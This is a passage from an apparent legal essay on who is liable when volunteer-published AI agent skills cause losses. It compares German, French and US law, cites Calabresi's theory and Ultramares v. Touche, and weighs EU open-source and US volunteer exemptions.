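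In Germany, a person who gives advice or a recommendation is normally not liable for the results unless a contract, a tort rule or another law makes them liable. German courts sometimes find an implied contract when an expert gives information that is clearly very important to the recipient, but this would be hard to establish with thousands of unknown readers. In France, the firm would have to prove that publishing the wrong figure was a fault and that it caused the loss. The association could reply that the firm contributed to its own loss. If a court put 40% of the blame on the firm, the association would owe $48,000 and the firm would bear the remaining $32,000.

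So in variant B, the freight firm would probably bear the whole loss in both the US and Germany, although the association could have prevented the error at the lowest cost. The outcome would fit Calabresi's theory better if the association sold the rates under a contract that made it responsible for checking them.

### Whether liability would end volunteer publishing

A volunteer who publishes a useful skill for free earns nothing to offset the risk of an $80,000 claim, and might take the skill offline even if it is better than any commercial alternative. In Ultramares v. Touche (1931), a case about careless auditors, the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo warned against exposing people to liability of unlimited size toward an unlimited number of strangers. Publishing a file that any agent can load creates a risk very close to the one he described.

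Some laws address the objection with exemptions. The EU excludes non-commercial open-source software from product liability and exempts open-source stewards from fines. It also lets a manufacturer agree not to recover compensation it has paid from a small software company whose component proves defective, though an injured person can still claim in full from the manufacturer. In the US, the Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 shields volunteers at non-profit organisations from liability for ordinary negligence, but it doesn't protect the organisations themselves or someone who publishes a skill on their own.

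The exemptions reduce the risk to volunteers, but someone still bears the loss. A company that builds a volunteer's code into a product takes over the liability. The company is better placed than the volunteer to test the code and buy insurance, and it earns money from the product. This arrangement fits Calabresi's theory well.

Liability rules work less well when an agent finds a volunteer's skill on GitHub and runs it with no company in between. The volunteer is exempt, and the client's maker can argue that it only made it technically possible to load skills. A private person whose data the skill destroyed might then have nobody to claim from. The maker's argument would be weaker if the client had a built-in marketplace from which the agent installed skills automatically, because a court could see that as the maker's consent to their integration.
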